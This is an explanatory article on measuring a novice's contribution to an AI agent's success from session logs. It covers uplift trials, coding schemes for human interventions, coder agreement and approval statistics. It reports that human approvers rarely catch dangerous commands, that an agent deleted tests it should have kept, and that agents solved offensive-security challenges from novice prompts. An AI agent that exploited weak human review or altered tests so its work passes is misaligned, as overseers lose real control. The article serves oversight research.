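# Measuring a novice's contribution to an AI agent's success from interaction logs

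## What does it mean to say that a novice contributed to an agent's success?

An AI agent is an AI model with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that takes many actions in a row towards a goal. A person starts it with a request and may then watch it, approve what it proposes, correct it or redirect it. A novice is someone with no training or experience in the domain of the task, however skilled they may be with AI tools. When a novice's agent succeeds at something the novice could not have done alone, we can ask how much the novice contributed. The main evidence is the session log, a time-ordered record of the person's messages, the agent's messages and tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running one command), and the results of those calls.

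### Agents, chatbots and uplift studies

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges that researchers have no agreed definition of an agent, and defines one as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. Those tools change what the person has to do. Someone who asks a chatbot for help gets text back, which they must understand and act on. They must also notice when a step fails and return with a better question, and a lack of skill can show at any of these points. An agent carries out the steps and reads the results itself, but the person still has to say what they want and answer when the agent stops. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that a typical session with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had about four exchanges, and that each prompt led to around ten actions on average.

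Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance caused by access to AI. An uplift study measures it by giving people the same task under different conditions, called arms, preferably with random assignment. The simplest design has two arms. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices a set of laboratory tasks, some with language models and the rest with only the internet. Of the novices with language models, 5.2% completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference well within chance. Because of results like this one, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) objects to the word "uplift", which presupposes an improvement when access to AI may change nothing or make performance worse.

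A two-arm study asks whether the AI helps the person. It cannot tell us whether the person helps the AI. Suppose that 10% of novices solve some exercise alone and 80% solve it with an agent. The 70 points between them are the effect of access. But the 80% could arise because the agent solves the exercise 80% of the time whoever is sitting there, or because it manages 30% unaided and the novices' interventions do the rest. To tell these apart, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend a third arm in which the AI works alone. It exposes the cases where the joint result is "simply the model's output relayed through a human". (They also define ratios for uplift and for synergy, the case in which the pair beats either member alone.)

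Two studies from the research organisation RAND show how large the gap can be. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 157 participants, half of whom could use AI models from 2025. Nearly all failed the harder security challenges, with or without AI. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code. It solved each in under an hour from prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the human did little beyond working around hung processes. RAND's researchers ran these tests themselves, so the title's claim about novices is an inference from how little security knowledge the prompts contained. Still, a trial arm of novices using the agent would presumably score very well on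 those challenges, but the score would not show what the novices had contributed.

### One invented session

Suppose that a novice asks an agent to solve a security training exercise, of the kind in which the solver has to find a hidden string of text and submit it to the training site. The agent eventually finds the string and the site accepts it. The log looks like this:

| Entry in the log | Count | Example |
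|---|---|---|
| Opening request | 1 | The novice asks the agent to solve the exercise |
| Tool calls | 40 | The agent opens a file or runs a command |
| Approvals | 24 | The novice agrees to a command the agent has proposed |
| Steering messages | 3 | The novice tells the agent to leave one page and try another |
| Error corrections | 1 | The novice reports that the site rejected the agent's first answer |
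| Goal reformulations | 1 | The novice asks for a written explanation as well |

An intervention is any human input after the opening request that could change what the agent does. This log has 29 interventions of four kinds. An *approval* gives permission for an action the agent has proposed. Anthropic says Claude Code asks for approval before each action unless the user changes the settings. In the invented session, 24 tool calls needed permission and 16 went ahead without it. A *steering message* changes the agent's approach but not the goal. An *error correction* points out or fixes the agent's mistake. A *goal reformulation* changes what counts as success, or adds or drops a requirement.

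People do all of these things in practice, but in very unequal amounts. In a sample of 500,000 user interruptions of Claude Code, Anthropic found that 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections and 5% were to change the requirements. The kinds can also be hard for users to tell apart. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) had 20 people carry out web tasks with an agent, and some noticed only while watching it work that they had never said which brand of toothpaste they wanted. Telling the agent the brand may feel like correcting it. But the agent had made no mistake given the request as written, and the message adds a requirement, so it is a goal reformulation.

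The invented session is longer than most real ones, but its ratio of tool calls to user messages is ordinary. The novice types six messages (the opening request and the five interventions that are not approvals), so the agent makes nearly seven tool calls per message. Anthropic found about five actions per prompt in sessions where the user appeared to be a novice, compared with twelve for experts.

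### Work, difference made and blame

Asking how much a novice contributed could mean asking who did the work, whose input changed the outcome, or who is to blame for it. These questions can have different answers.

The log is the most direct evidence of who did the work. The agent made all 40 tool calls, so if work means operating the tools, the agent did all of it. Software researchers can similarly count lines of code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to share them. In 41% of sessions the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that went into the project, and in 25% the human wrote all of it. But even where the agent wrote practically everything, the most common type of user was an "expert nitpicker", who keeps a steady goal and meticulously corrects the agent's output. Who wrote the code is therefore a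 poor guide to who directed the work. The shares also depend on the unit of work. When Anthropic attributed decisions instead, it found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it.

A percentage is not a useful measure of the novice's contribution. The invented log has 29 interventions and 40 tool calls, so the human supplied 42% of the 69 actions, but that figure doesn't measure how much the interventions contributed to the agent's success. The geneticist Richard Lewontin explained why in a 1974 essay, reprinted as Lewontin (2006), *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*. We can fairly compare two bricklayers' contributions by counting the bricks each man lays, but if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin argued that when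 causes interact, no one can divide a single result between them, though we can study how the result varies as the causes vary. A novice and an agent are more like the mortar mixer and the bricklayer, because a steering message has its effect only through the tool calls that follow it, and the same message may rescue one agent but make no difference to another that was about to change course anyway.

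The more useful question is how the outcome would have changed if the novice's input had been different. The answer depends on which alternative we compare it with. If the novice had ignored the agent's requests for permission, the agent would have stopped at the first one, so every approval was necessary compared with silence. But the approvals made no difference compared with a script that says yes to every request. The claim that the novice's approvals were crucial is therefore neither true nor false until we specify the alternative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls this alternative the comparator and recommends defining it explicitly.

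Making a difference is also a matter of degree. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018) uses the example of an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, any one of the six supporters could have changed the result by switching. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before one voter's choice mattered. The paper defines a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make that cause decisive. Each supporter in the close election has a degree of 1, and each voter in the landslide has a degree of 1/6. "Responsibility" here measures only how critical a cause was and implies no moral judgment. The same idea applies to interventions, so a steering message counts for less if several other things in the session would have corrected the agent's course without it.

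Blame differs from responsibility because it depends on what people knew. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, illustrates this with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, though none knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the other nine, whose shots made no difference, have 0. Yet all ten have the same degree of blame, 1/10.

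People also distinguish between how much someone is to blame for an outcome and how much difference they made to it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked participants to read a story about a user, an AI system and the hacking of some bank accounts. When the user ordered the hacking and the AI carried it out, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. But their estimates of how likely the outcome would have been without the user and without the AI did not differ significantly. Because these are opinions about a fictional crime, they are evidence of how people assign blame, but not of what a real novice contributes to an agent's success.

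A log can help us judge who is to blame, but it can't settle the question. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) makes this point about records of who contributed what in human-AI work. Whether a contribution was legitimate, and who must answer for the harm, depends on the obligations and norms of the setting. A person who starts an attack with one sentence and then presses "yes" may be as guilty as any expert, despite contributing no skill.

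### Essential component or trigger

To ask about difference made in a way that experiments can answer, we need to fix the comparator. Let it be a stand-in: a script that replaces the person after the opening request, approves every action and otherwise replies only "continue". Write p<sub>N</sub> for the chance that the agent succeeds with the novice's later inputs, and p<sub>S</sub> for the chance that it succeeds with the stand-in, starting from the same opening request. The difference the novice makes is

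d = p<sub>N</sub> − p<sub>S</sub>.

If d is greater than zero, the novice is an *essential component* of the success. If d is zero, the novice is a *trigger*, who supplied the opening request and then added nothing beyond what the stand-in would have added. The novice is also only a trigger if d is negative, which can happen when a person with no knowledge of the field steers the agent away from a good approach.

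"Essential" has a weaker meaning here than in everyday English. A novice who raises the chance of success from 60% to 70% counts as essential, even though the agent would usually have succeeded without them. A trigger is also a cause of everything that followed, in the sense that there would have been no session without the opening request.

Back to the invented session. The 24 approvals drop out at once, because the stand-in would have given them too. The novice's claim to be essential rests on five messages. Perhaps the error correction mattered most: the novice reported that the site had rejected the agent's answer, and the agent went on to find the right one. But the agent might have checked the answer itself if nobody had spoken. A single success fits a p<sub>S</sub> of 10% as well as one of 90%, so this log alone cannot decide the matter. The goal reformulation raises a different difficulty.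 The stand-in would never have asked for a written explanation. If success means the solved exercise, that message may have contributed nothing; if it means the exercise with the explanation, the novice helped to set the very standard by which we judge the session. (Studies that look only at the finished product miss this shaping of goals, as Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, point out.)

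An essential component also doesn't have to be a skilled one. Reporting a rejected answer takes no knowledge of security. The same may be true of dealing with the hung processes in the RAND tests. If "continue" would not have got the agent moving again, the human who got it moving was essential, even though many people could have given the same help.

### Why risk assessors care

Many estimates of misuse risk assume that most people who would like to do serious harm do not know how. AI companies therefore test whether their models help novices. In 2025 several companies released models with stronger safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an international review of the evidence. If the person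 directing an agent is only a trigger, lack of skill no longer limits who can do harm, but access to a capable agent, the safeguards on that agent, and the wish to use it still do. If the person is essential, the number of people capable of harm depends largely on whether they must supply something rare, such as an unusual kind of judgement, or something common, such as the patience to restart a stuck program.

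The evidence so far is mixed. The RAND tests suggest that the person needs to contribute very little. But in everyday use of Claude Code, Anthropic found that sessions with an apparent novice reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher, even when comparing similar tasks. I would be wary of treating that gap as a measure of the value of skill.

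The model rated expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make its user look like a novice. The tasks also differ, because a training exercise has a written goal from the start, while everyday users have to work out what they want and recognise it when they get it.

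## What does a session log record, and how are the human's inputs classified?

Before we can ask whether the novice's five messages made a difference, someone has to find them in the log and give each one a label from a fixed list. Social scientists call this coding. Two coders with different lists, or different ideas of what counts as one input, can get very different totals from the same session.

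### From raw record to units

*Wink* (2026), a paper on catching coding agents' mistakes while they work, represents a session as a sequence of user messages, agent messages, actions and the resulting observations. Real logs hold more than this. For example, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code lists a separate timestamped event for each prompt, text response, permission decision and tool result. Every event carries an identifier for the prompt that triggered it, so an annotator can retrieve everything the agent did in response to one message.

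Some of these events are easy to misread. Claude Code logs a prompt event even on turns that it starts itself, so the number of prompt events can exceed the number of things a person typed. By default it also hides the text of prompts, so a coder can count messages but not label them. A tool call that the person rejects produces a permission decision but no result, so anyone who reads only the results will miss every refusal. The permission events include a field for the source of each decision, such as a click or a rule that someone set earlier, which lets a coder separate the 24 commands the invented novice approved from the 16 calls that ran without a request for approval.

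Coders should also give more weight to what the agent did than to its own account of it. For *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents. These users doubted that agent-written summaries were reliable and preferred records of observable actions. The researchers also tested 20 people on what an agent had done and where it had gone wrong. Those with a visual trace answered 95% of questions correctly, compared with 76% for those with ordinary logs, so a coder who works from raw logs will probably misread some sessions.

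The next step is to divide the log into units. Baumann and colleagues use turns, each starting with a user's prompt and ending with the agent's response. Anthropic's study of expertise instead uses decisions, which a model lists and credits to the user or to Claude. This method captures choices the user made in the opening request, but coders must first agree on what counts as a decision. For interventions, the best unit is often smaller than a message. For example, "The site rejected that answer, and can you write up how you did it?" contains an error correction and a goal reformulation, so a coder should split it in two.

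### A coding scheme

Eight labels cover nearly everything a person does after the opening request. The coder goes down the table and applies the first rule that fits.

| Label | Decision rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reformulation | A result that would have counted as success before the input might not count now, or the reverse | "Write an explanation as well" |
| Error correction | The goal is the same, and the input points out or repairs something the agent got wrong | "The site rejected that answer" |
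| Steering message | The goal is the same, and the input asks for a different approach without identifying a mistake | "Leave this page and try another" |
| Answer | The input supplies information the agent asked for | "Use the second file" |
| Takeover | The person carries out a step of the task | The novice edits a file by hand |
| Technical help | The person repairs the session or the equipment, not the work | The novice restarts a frozen program |
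| Stop | The person blocks or halts an action and offers no alternative | "No" to a proposed command |
| Approval | The person permits a proposed action and adds nothing else | "Yes" to a proposed command |

Goal reformulation comes first because a coder must know what the person asked for before calling something a mistake. It also takes priority when the person is answering the agent's question, so a reply that names the brand of toothpaste to buy is a goal reformulation even though it is also an answer. To code a message as an error correction rather than steering, the coder should be able to cite the earlier log entry that was wrong. A message that says only "continue" is an approval if the agent has proposed a next step, and technical help if the agent has stalled without proposing one.

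Published schemes classify inputs differently, so their counts are hard to compare. Baumann and colleagues label prompts that push back against the agent as corrections, rejections or failure reports. Their "correction" label includes pointing out factual errors, redirecting the approach and changing the requirements, so a count of their corrections combines three of the labels in the table.

In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), a team of agents translated six programs from one programming language to another, and a person intervened 29 times. The paper sorts these interventions into ten clarifications of the task, seven clarifications of the workflow, six corrections of agent misbehaviour, three design decisions and three restarts. Some are easy to recode. The restarts are technical help, and reprimanding an agent for deleting 21 tests that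 it should have kept consistent with the program is an error correction. But one clarification told the agents that success meant passing every test. The coder needs the original instructions to classify it, because it was a goal reformulation if they allowed partial success and an error correction if they didn't.

The total of 29 also reflects choices about what to count. The agents raised 125 requests for help, and an automated stand-in for the user settled 96 of them before they reached the person. The paper leaves out four further repairs because they took only seconds. (The person was one of the paper's authors, so these are certainly not a novice's interventions.)

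### Inputs the agent asked for and inputs the person volunteered

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HAS-BENCH*, a benchmark in which a language model plays the human, classify human input by the thing it acts on. Their three channels are:

- *Clarification* acts on input: it supplies missing or ambiguous information that the agent needs for the task.
- *Feedback* acts on output: it evaluates or corrects a plan, draft or result that already exists.
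- *Control* acts on action: it determines whether, how or by whom an action is carried out.

When an input could belong to more than one channel, the coder judges it by its effect rather than its wording, checking for control first, then feedback, then clarification. "Do not send that message" is control if it blocks a message the agent is about to send. "The draft is too informal" is feedback. Asking a person to log in is control because it hands them an action, but asking which account to use is clarification.

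We still need the eight labels alongside these channels. Approvals, stops and takeovers all fall under control, and error corrections usually fall under feedback, but goal reformulations have no channel of their own. The hypothetical novice's request for a written explanation falls under clarification, along with a reply about which file to open. Only the request changes what counts as success, and we need that distinction to determine what the novice contributed.

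Wu and colleagues also separate inputs that the agent requested from inputs that the human initiated, a distinction any coding scheme should record. An agent that asks which of two files to open has already noticed that something is missing and worked out what it needs, whereas a novice who interrupts to report a rejected answer has noticed the problem without being asked. The distinction also affects the comparison with the stand-in. The log marks where the agent requested input, so a researcher can substitute "continue" there and see what the agent does. Where the human volunteered an input, the stand-in would have sent nothing, and the agent would have carried on with what it was doing.

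Volunteered inputs aren't necessarily more valuable than requested ones. An agent that needs a password can't proceed without it, while unrequested advice may be useless or harmful. The mix of requested and volunteered inputs also varies with the system. All 29 interventions in the translation study came after the agents had asked for help. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, but users pushed back in about 46%.

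### How much knowledge an input carried

The label for an input doesn't tell us how much skill it took. "Try another page" is a steering message, and so is an experienced tester's advice about where a particular kind of program tends to fail. Each input therefore needs a second label for its content:

- *Domain knowledge*: someone without training in the field would be unlikely to know it.
- *Common sense*: an attentive adult could supply it from what is on the screen.
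- *No information*: the person could have sent it without reading anything.

The coder judges each message by its content, regardless of who sent it, so a novice who pastes in a tip from a security forum has supplied domain knowledge. This is one advantage over Anthropic's expertise ratings, which give each session a single score and so can miss an expert message that may have mattered in a session where the user otherwise seems to be a novice.

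The stand-in could have sent most of the inputs that contain no information. Refusals are harder to classify. A bare "no" contains no explanation, but the stand-in never refuses, and the human may have refused because they knew what the command would do.

### Coding the invented session

Suppose two coders classify the messages in a log separately and disagree on only one, the novice's "Didn't you already try that?", after which the agent moves on to another page. Coder A calls it a steering message because it prompted a new approach. Coder B calls it an error correction because repeating a failed step is a mistake. They check the log and find that the earlier attempt was on a different page, so the agent had not repeated a failed step. They agree to classify the message as steering.

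| Human input | Count | Label | Requested by the agent? | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to a command | 24 | Approval | Yes | No information |
| "Leave this page and try another" | 2 | Steering message | No | Common sense |
| "Didn't you already try that?" | 1 | Steering message | No | Common sense |
| "The site rejected that answer" | 1 | Error correction | No | Common sense |
| "Write an explanation as well" | 1 | Goal reformulation | No | Common sense |

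So all five messages that distinguish the novice from the stand-in were volunteered, and none required any knowledge of security.

### Agreement between coders

The two coders gave the same label to 28 of the 29 interventions, or 97%. That sounds excellent, but most of the inputs were approvals, and two people who handed out labels at random in the same proportions would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write p<sub>o</sub> for the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> for the agreement expected by chance. Then

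κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Coder A used the labels approval, steering message, error correction and goal reformulation 24, 3, 1 and 1 times. Coder B used them 24, 2, 2 and 1 times. To get p<sub>e</sub>, we multiply the two coders' totals for each label, add up the products and divide by 29²:

p<sub>e</sub> = (24 × 24 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 + 1 × 1) / 841 = 0.70.

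Kappa is then (0.97 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 0.89 when calculated from unrounded values. But a program can pick out the approvals from the permission events, so agreement on them is weak evidence that the coders are reliable. The coders agreed on four of the remaining five messages (80%), chance agreement is 9/25 = 0.36, and kappa falls to 0.69. Five messages are far too few for a test, but including approvals also raises kappa in large samples. Researchers should exclude the approvals and report kappa for the inputs that required judgement.

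In a study by Baumann and colleagues, two of the researchers refined their definitions on ten prompts until they agreed on every label, then labelled 90 more independently. They agreed on 80 of the 90 (kappa = 0.83). When they sorted whole sessions by type of user, such as "expert nitpicker" or "vague requester", they agreed on only 71 of 90 (kappa = 0.66).

### Language models as coders

Researchers use language models to classify the messages because there are hundreds of thousands of them, too many to code by hand. Baumann and colleagues tested several models against 100 prompts whose labels the human coders had agreed on through discussion. The best model matched the humans' pushback labels on 74 prompts. They chose a much cheaper one that matched on 67, and they caution against taking its labels at face value. Errors at that rate may partly cancel out in an average over thousands of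 sessions. But in a single session like the invented one, a model that gets a third of its labels wrong would, on average, mislabel one or two of the five messages that matter.

The basic check is to compare the model's labels with hand-coded ones on a sample of the same kind of sessions and report agreement for each label separately, since a model can score well overall while missing most of the rare labels. Another check is to compare the labels with facts the software recorded. For example, more than 90% of the sessions that Anthropic's model classified as creating or modifying code did show code changes. Such checks don't cover every label, however, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth.

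Coders of either kind should also have only the information they need. Coders who know that a session succeeded may see insight in a message they would otherwise have called a guess. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used model coders that did not know which arm of the experiment a response came from.

*Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) has its model coder make a harder judgement at each step, namely whether intervening would make the agent more likely to complete the task than letting it continue. One of its guiding questions, which would also be useful to human coders, is whether the agent has already recognised the problem and begun to recover. But the coder has to see what happened next to answer it, which can introduce hindsight bias. The judgement about intervening also concerns a run that never took place, so only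 rerunning the session can test it.

### What logs leave out

A session log records almost nothing about reading and thinking. A novice who studies every command before clicking "yes" produces the same 24 approvals as one who isn't paying attention. Timestamps help a little, but a long pause could mean that the novice was thinking carefully or was away from the computer. Baumann and colleagues note that their measure of users' effort, characters typed, misses the time people spend reading the agent's work and planning what to ask. They also don't collect images, so a failure report that relies on a screenshot loses much of its content.

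Logs also omit whatever the person does in another window. If the invented novice submitted the first answer through their own browser, they carried out a step of the task, but the log contains only their message about the rejection. Zhang and colleagues logged every call to the models on their platform and still could not rule out that participants had used other models elsewhere. They filled part of the gap by collecting participants' notes, along with their best guess and confidence at regular intervals. Help from other people is just as hard to detect. If a friend who works in security dictates a message, the log records it as the novice's.

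Files can also change unobserved. *Before the First Edit?* (2026) points out that one published set of agent logs has no snapshot of the files at each step, and that an agent can change a file in ways the researchers were not monitoring. A person's manual edits could be missed for the same reasons.

A single session may also record only part of the work. In Claude Code, clearing the conversation starts a new session identifier, while resuming an old session keeps the old one, so an afternoon's work can be split across several sessions, or a week's work logged as one. Baumann and colleagues could match sessions unambiguously to finished code in only 47.7% of cases. Their data also lack sessions whose output the user abandoned entirely. They calculate that if a further 10% of all sessions had been abandoned and scored zero, the average success rating would fall from 73 to 66 out of 100. A novice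 might have learned what to ask for during those missing sessions.

Finally, anyone, including an attacker, can contribute before the session begins by approving whole classes of commands. Claude Code records those permissions as coming from "config", a category that covers personal rules, project settings and company policy without showing which one applied. After a user clicks "don't ask again", later commands that match the new rule also appear as "config". In non-interactive sessions, those later commands instead appear as the user's own approvals, so one click can look like many.

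Instructions written in advance are even harder to attribute. Yan and colleagues built a system that turns people's corrections into reusable "skills", which the agent loads in later tasks. Claude Code invoked a skill in 28% of the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected. If an expert wrote the skill and the novice typed only one sentence, the expert's knowledge will look like the agent's own ability in the log. To credit the right person, researchers need to save the settings, instruction files and skills with the log.

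## What do counts of interventions and approvals show, and where do they mislead?

Once every input in a log has a label, a program can count the labels across millions of sessions. The totals describe how involved people were, but they may not measure how much people contributed. The first difficulty is deciding what to count and what to divide by.

### One session, many rates

The simplest measure is the number of interventions per session. Dividing this number by the number of turns (a prompt and the agent's response) or tool calls adjusts for session length. Two other common measures are the share of tool calls that a person approved by hand and the time the agent runs between human inputs.

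Suppose that the agent in the invented session worked for 30 minutes, not counting the time it spent waiting for the novice. The novice approved 24 of its 40 tool calls by hand, or 60%. The other measures depend heavily on whether approvals count as interventions:

| Measure | All 29 interventions | Without the approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per session | 29 | 5 |
| Interventions per turn | 4.8 | 0.83 |
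| Interventions per tool call | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| Average run between human inputs | 1 minute | 5 minutes |

Even within the last column, the choice of denominator changes the impression. The novice's interventions can be correctly reported as five in six turns or as one every eight tool calls, but the first suggests close supervision and the second only occasional checks.

The rate per turn has another defect. Every message the person types starts a new turn, so a session with T turns has T − 1 messages after the opening request. If all of them count as interventions, the rate is (T − 1)/T, which depends only on the session's length. Researchers who count by turn therefore count only particular kinds of input, and the rate depends heavily on which kinds they choose. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code while it was working in 4.5% of turns, about a tenth of the rate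 at which they pushed back.

Guo and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which an intervention is an unbroken stretch in which the person takes over and acts. Their *intervention frequency* is the number of such stretches divided by the total number of actions, and their *intervention intensity* is the number of human actions divided by the number of agent actions. In their ten standard web tasks, people took an average of 1.6 steps per task and the agent took 7.1. The invented novice never operated a tool, so both measures are zero. Depending on the definition, the same log contains 29 interventions, five or none. Guo and colleagues also record how late in the task the person acted and how often the agent got control back afterwards, which helps distinguish people who fix a step and return to watching from people who finish the task themselves.

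### Anthropic's study of agent autonomy

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy applied such measures on a much larger scale. It covered interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, and individual tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the underlying data instead of reading it themselves.

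People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, fewer approvals do not mean that people have stopped supervising.

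There are other possible explanations. Anthropic points out that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and that the default settings lead newcomers to approve each action. People who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group, since those who disliked handing over control may have quit earlier.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate doubled on the hardest of four categories of task. Anthropic does not limit the average number of interventions to that category, so we can't tell whether people intervened less in the sessions where success improved. The two changes therefore don't show that the human had become less necessary.

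An earlier analysis by Anthropic compared internal transcripts from February and August 2025. Human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1, and the average longest run of tool calls without human input grew from 9.8 to 21.2. Claude's ratings of task difficulty rose over the same period, so easier work does not explain the change. The figures from this analysis and the later one should not be joined into one trend. For August 2025, this one gives 4.1 human turns and the later one gives 5.4 interventions, so they must be counting different things or sampling different sessions.

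The autonomy study also sorted both the interruptions and the agent's own stops by reason. These were the most common:

| Why people interrupted Claude Code | Why Claude Code stopped itself |
|---|---|
| To supply technical context or corrections (32%) | To offer a choice between approaches (35%) |
| It was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%) | To gather diagnostic information or test results (21%) |
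| They had enough help to continue alone (7%) | To clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) | To ask for credentials or access (12%) |
| To change the requirements (5%) | To get approval or confirmation (11%) |

Many of these inputs need no training in the field. Anyone can notice that a program has stopped responding, and supplying a password takes no expertise. Technical corrections are the most likely to reflect domain knowledge, but that category could also include a user telling the agent which folder a file is in. Choosing between approaches might require judgement, or the user might just accept the first option the agent listed.

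Baumann and colleagues found an interruption rate close to Anthropic's figure for new users. But Anthropic reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it, whereas Baumann and colleagues found the opposite. Part of the reason may be that Baumann and colleagues appear to count uses of a dedicated question tool, so they would miss a question at the end of an ordinary reply.

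Running time is also hard to interpret. Anthropic found that the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Agents were therefore working alone for longer in only about one turn in a thousand. A faster model would also shorten every turn, even if the person did nothing differently.

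A change of settings can have a larger effect than either. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. In this mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous, so the user sees far fewer requests for permission. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. A researcher who compares logs from before and after the change without checking the permission settings could easily mistake its effect for greater skill or trust among users.

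### Why a low count is ambiguous

A novice who says nothing while an agent makes 30 tool calls may trust the agent because it has done well before, may be looking at their phone, or may be reading every line without being able to tell a good step from a bad one.

This last possibility matters most for novices. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that a person who approves an agent's actions has to assess each decision as an expert in the task would, while keeping track of the agent's plan and what it has already done. A novice by definition lacks that expertise. Anthropic notes about its own results that people can supervise a software agent by testing its output, but that in some fields checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it. A lack of interventions may therefore mean that the work is going well if the user is an expert,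 but a novice may just not have recognised a problem.

Silence can also mean that the person has given up. Anthropic's study of expertise examined sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests. Among users who appeared to be novices, 19% of these sessions ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Such a session may contain very few interventions even though the agent needed help.

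High counts are no better as a measure of contribution. The apparent novices in that study had more than twice as many prompts per action as the experts, yet they succeeded less often.

### How much an approval can tell us

Someone who approves every request does what the stand-in would do, and information theory gives a way to say how little we learn from watching them. If a person approves a fraction p of requests, the *entropy* of each yes/no decision, in bits, is

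H(p) = −p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p).

The entropy of an approval decision measures how hard the decision is to predict for someone who knows only the overall approval rate. It is 0 bits if the person always approves and 1 bit if they approve half the time. Entropy is also an upper limit on how much the decision can reveal about anything else, including whether the person understood the command.

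Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97% and reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval before it starts work.

| Decision | Approval rate | Entropy per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts, earlier figure | 93% | 0.37 bits |
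| Permission prompts, August 2026 | 97% | 0.19 bits |
| Plans, August 2026 | 61% | 0.96 bits |
| The invented novice's approvals | 100% | 0 bits |

One decision about a plan can therefore carry as much information as five decisions about permission prompts. The 97% approval rate is an average over many people, so the average entropy per person is probably lower than 0.19 bits. For example, if three-quarters of users approved everything and the rest approved 88%, the overall rate would still be 97%, but the average entropy would be only 0.13 bits.

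The invented novice could have been paying attention and still approved all 24 requests. A person who approves each request with a probability of 97%, independently of the others, has a 48% chance of approving 24 in a row, so we can't distinguish the novice from a typical user by this record. High entropy doesn't prove good judgement either, since a person who tossed a coin over each request would score a full bit.

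To find out whether people examine what they approve, researchers need requests that a careful person would refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Of the 1,053, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers might have taken more care on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to support its switch to auto mode. Even so, such a low refusal rate makes it hard to treat an ordinary approval as evidence that the person examined the request.

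People are better at spotting threats when they expect them. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a timed browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands. The average player caught about two-thirds of the threats, although 7% of players approved every prompt. About a third of the commands were threats, far more than in normal work, and the players knew that their task was to find them.

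Survey evidence gives us little reason to assume that careful people are careful when they approve an agent's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference well within chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who did not (70% compared with 43%). All of these figures are self-reported.

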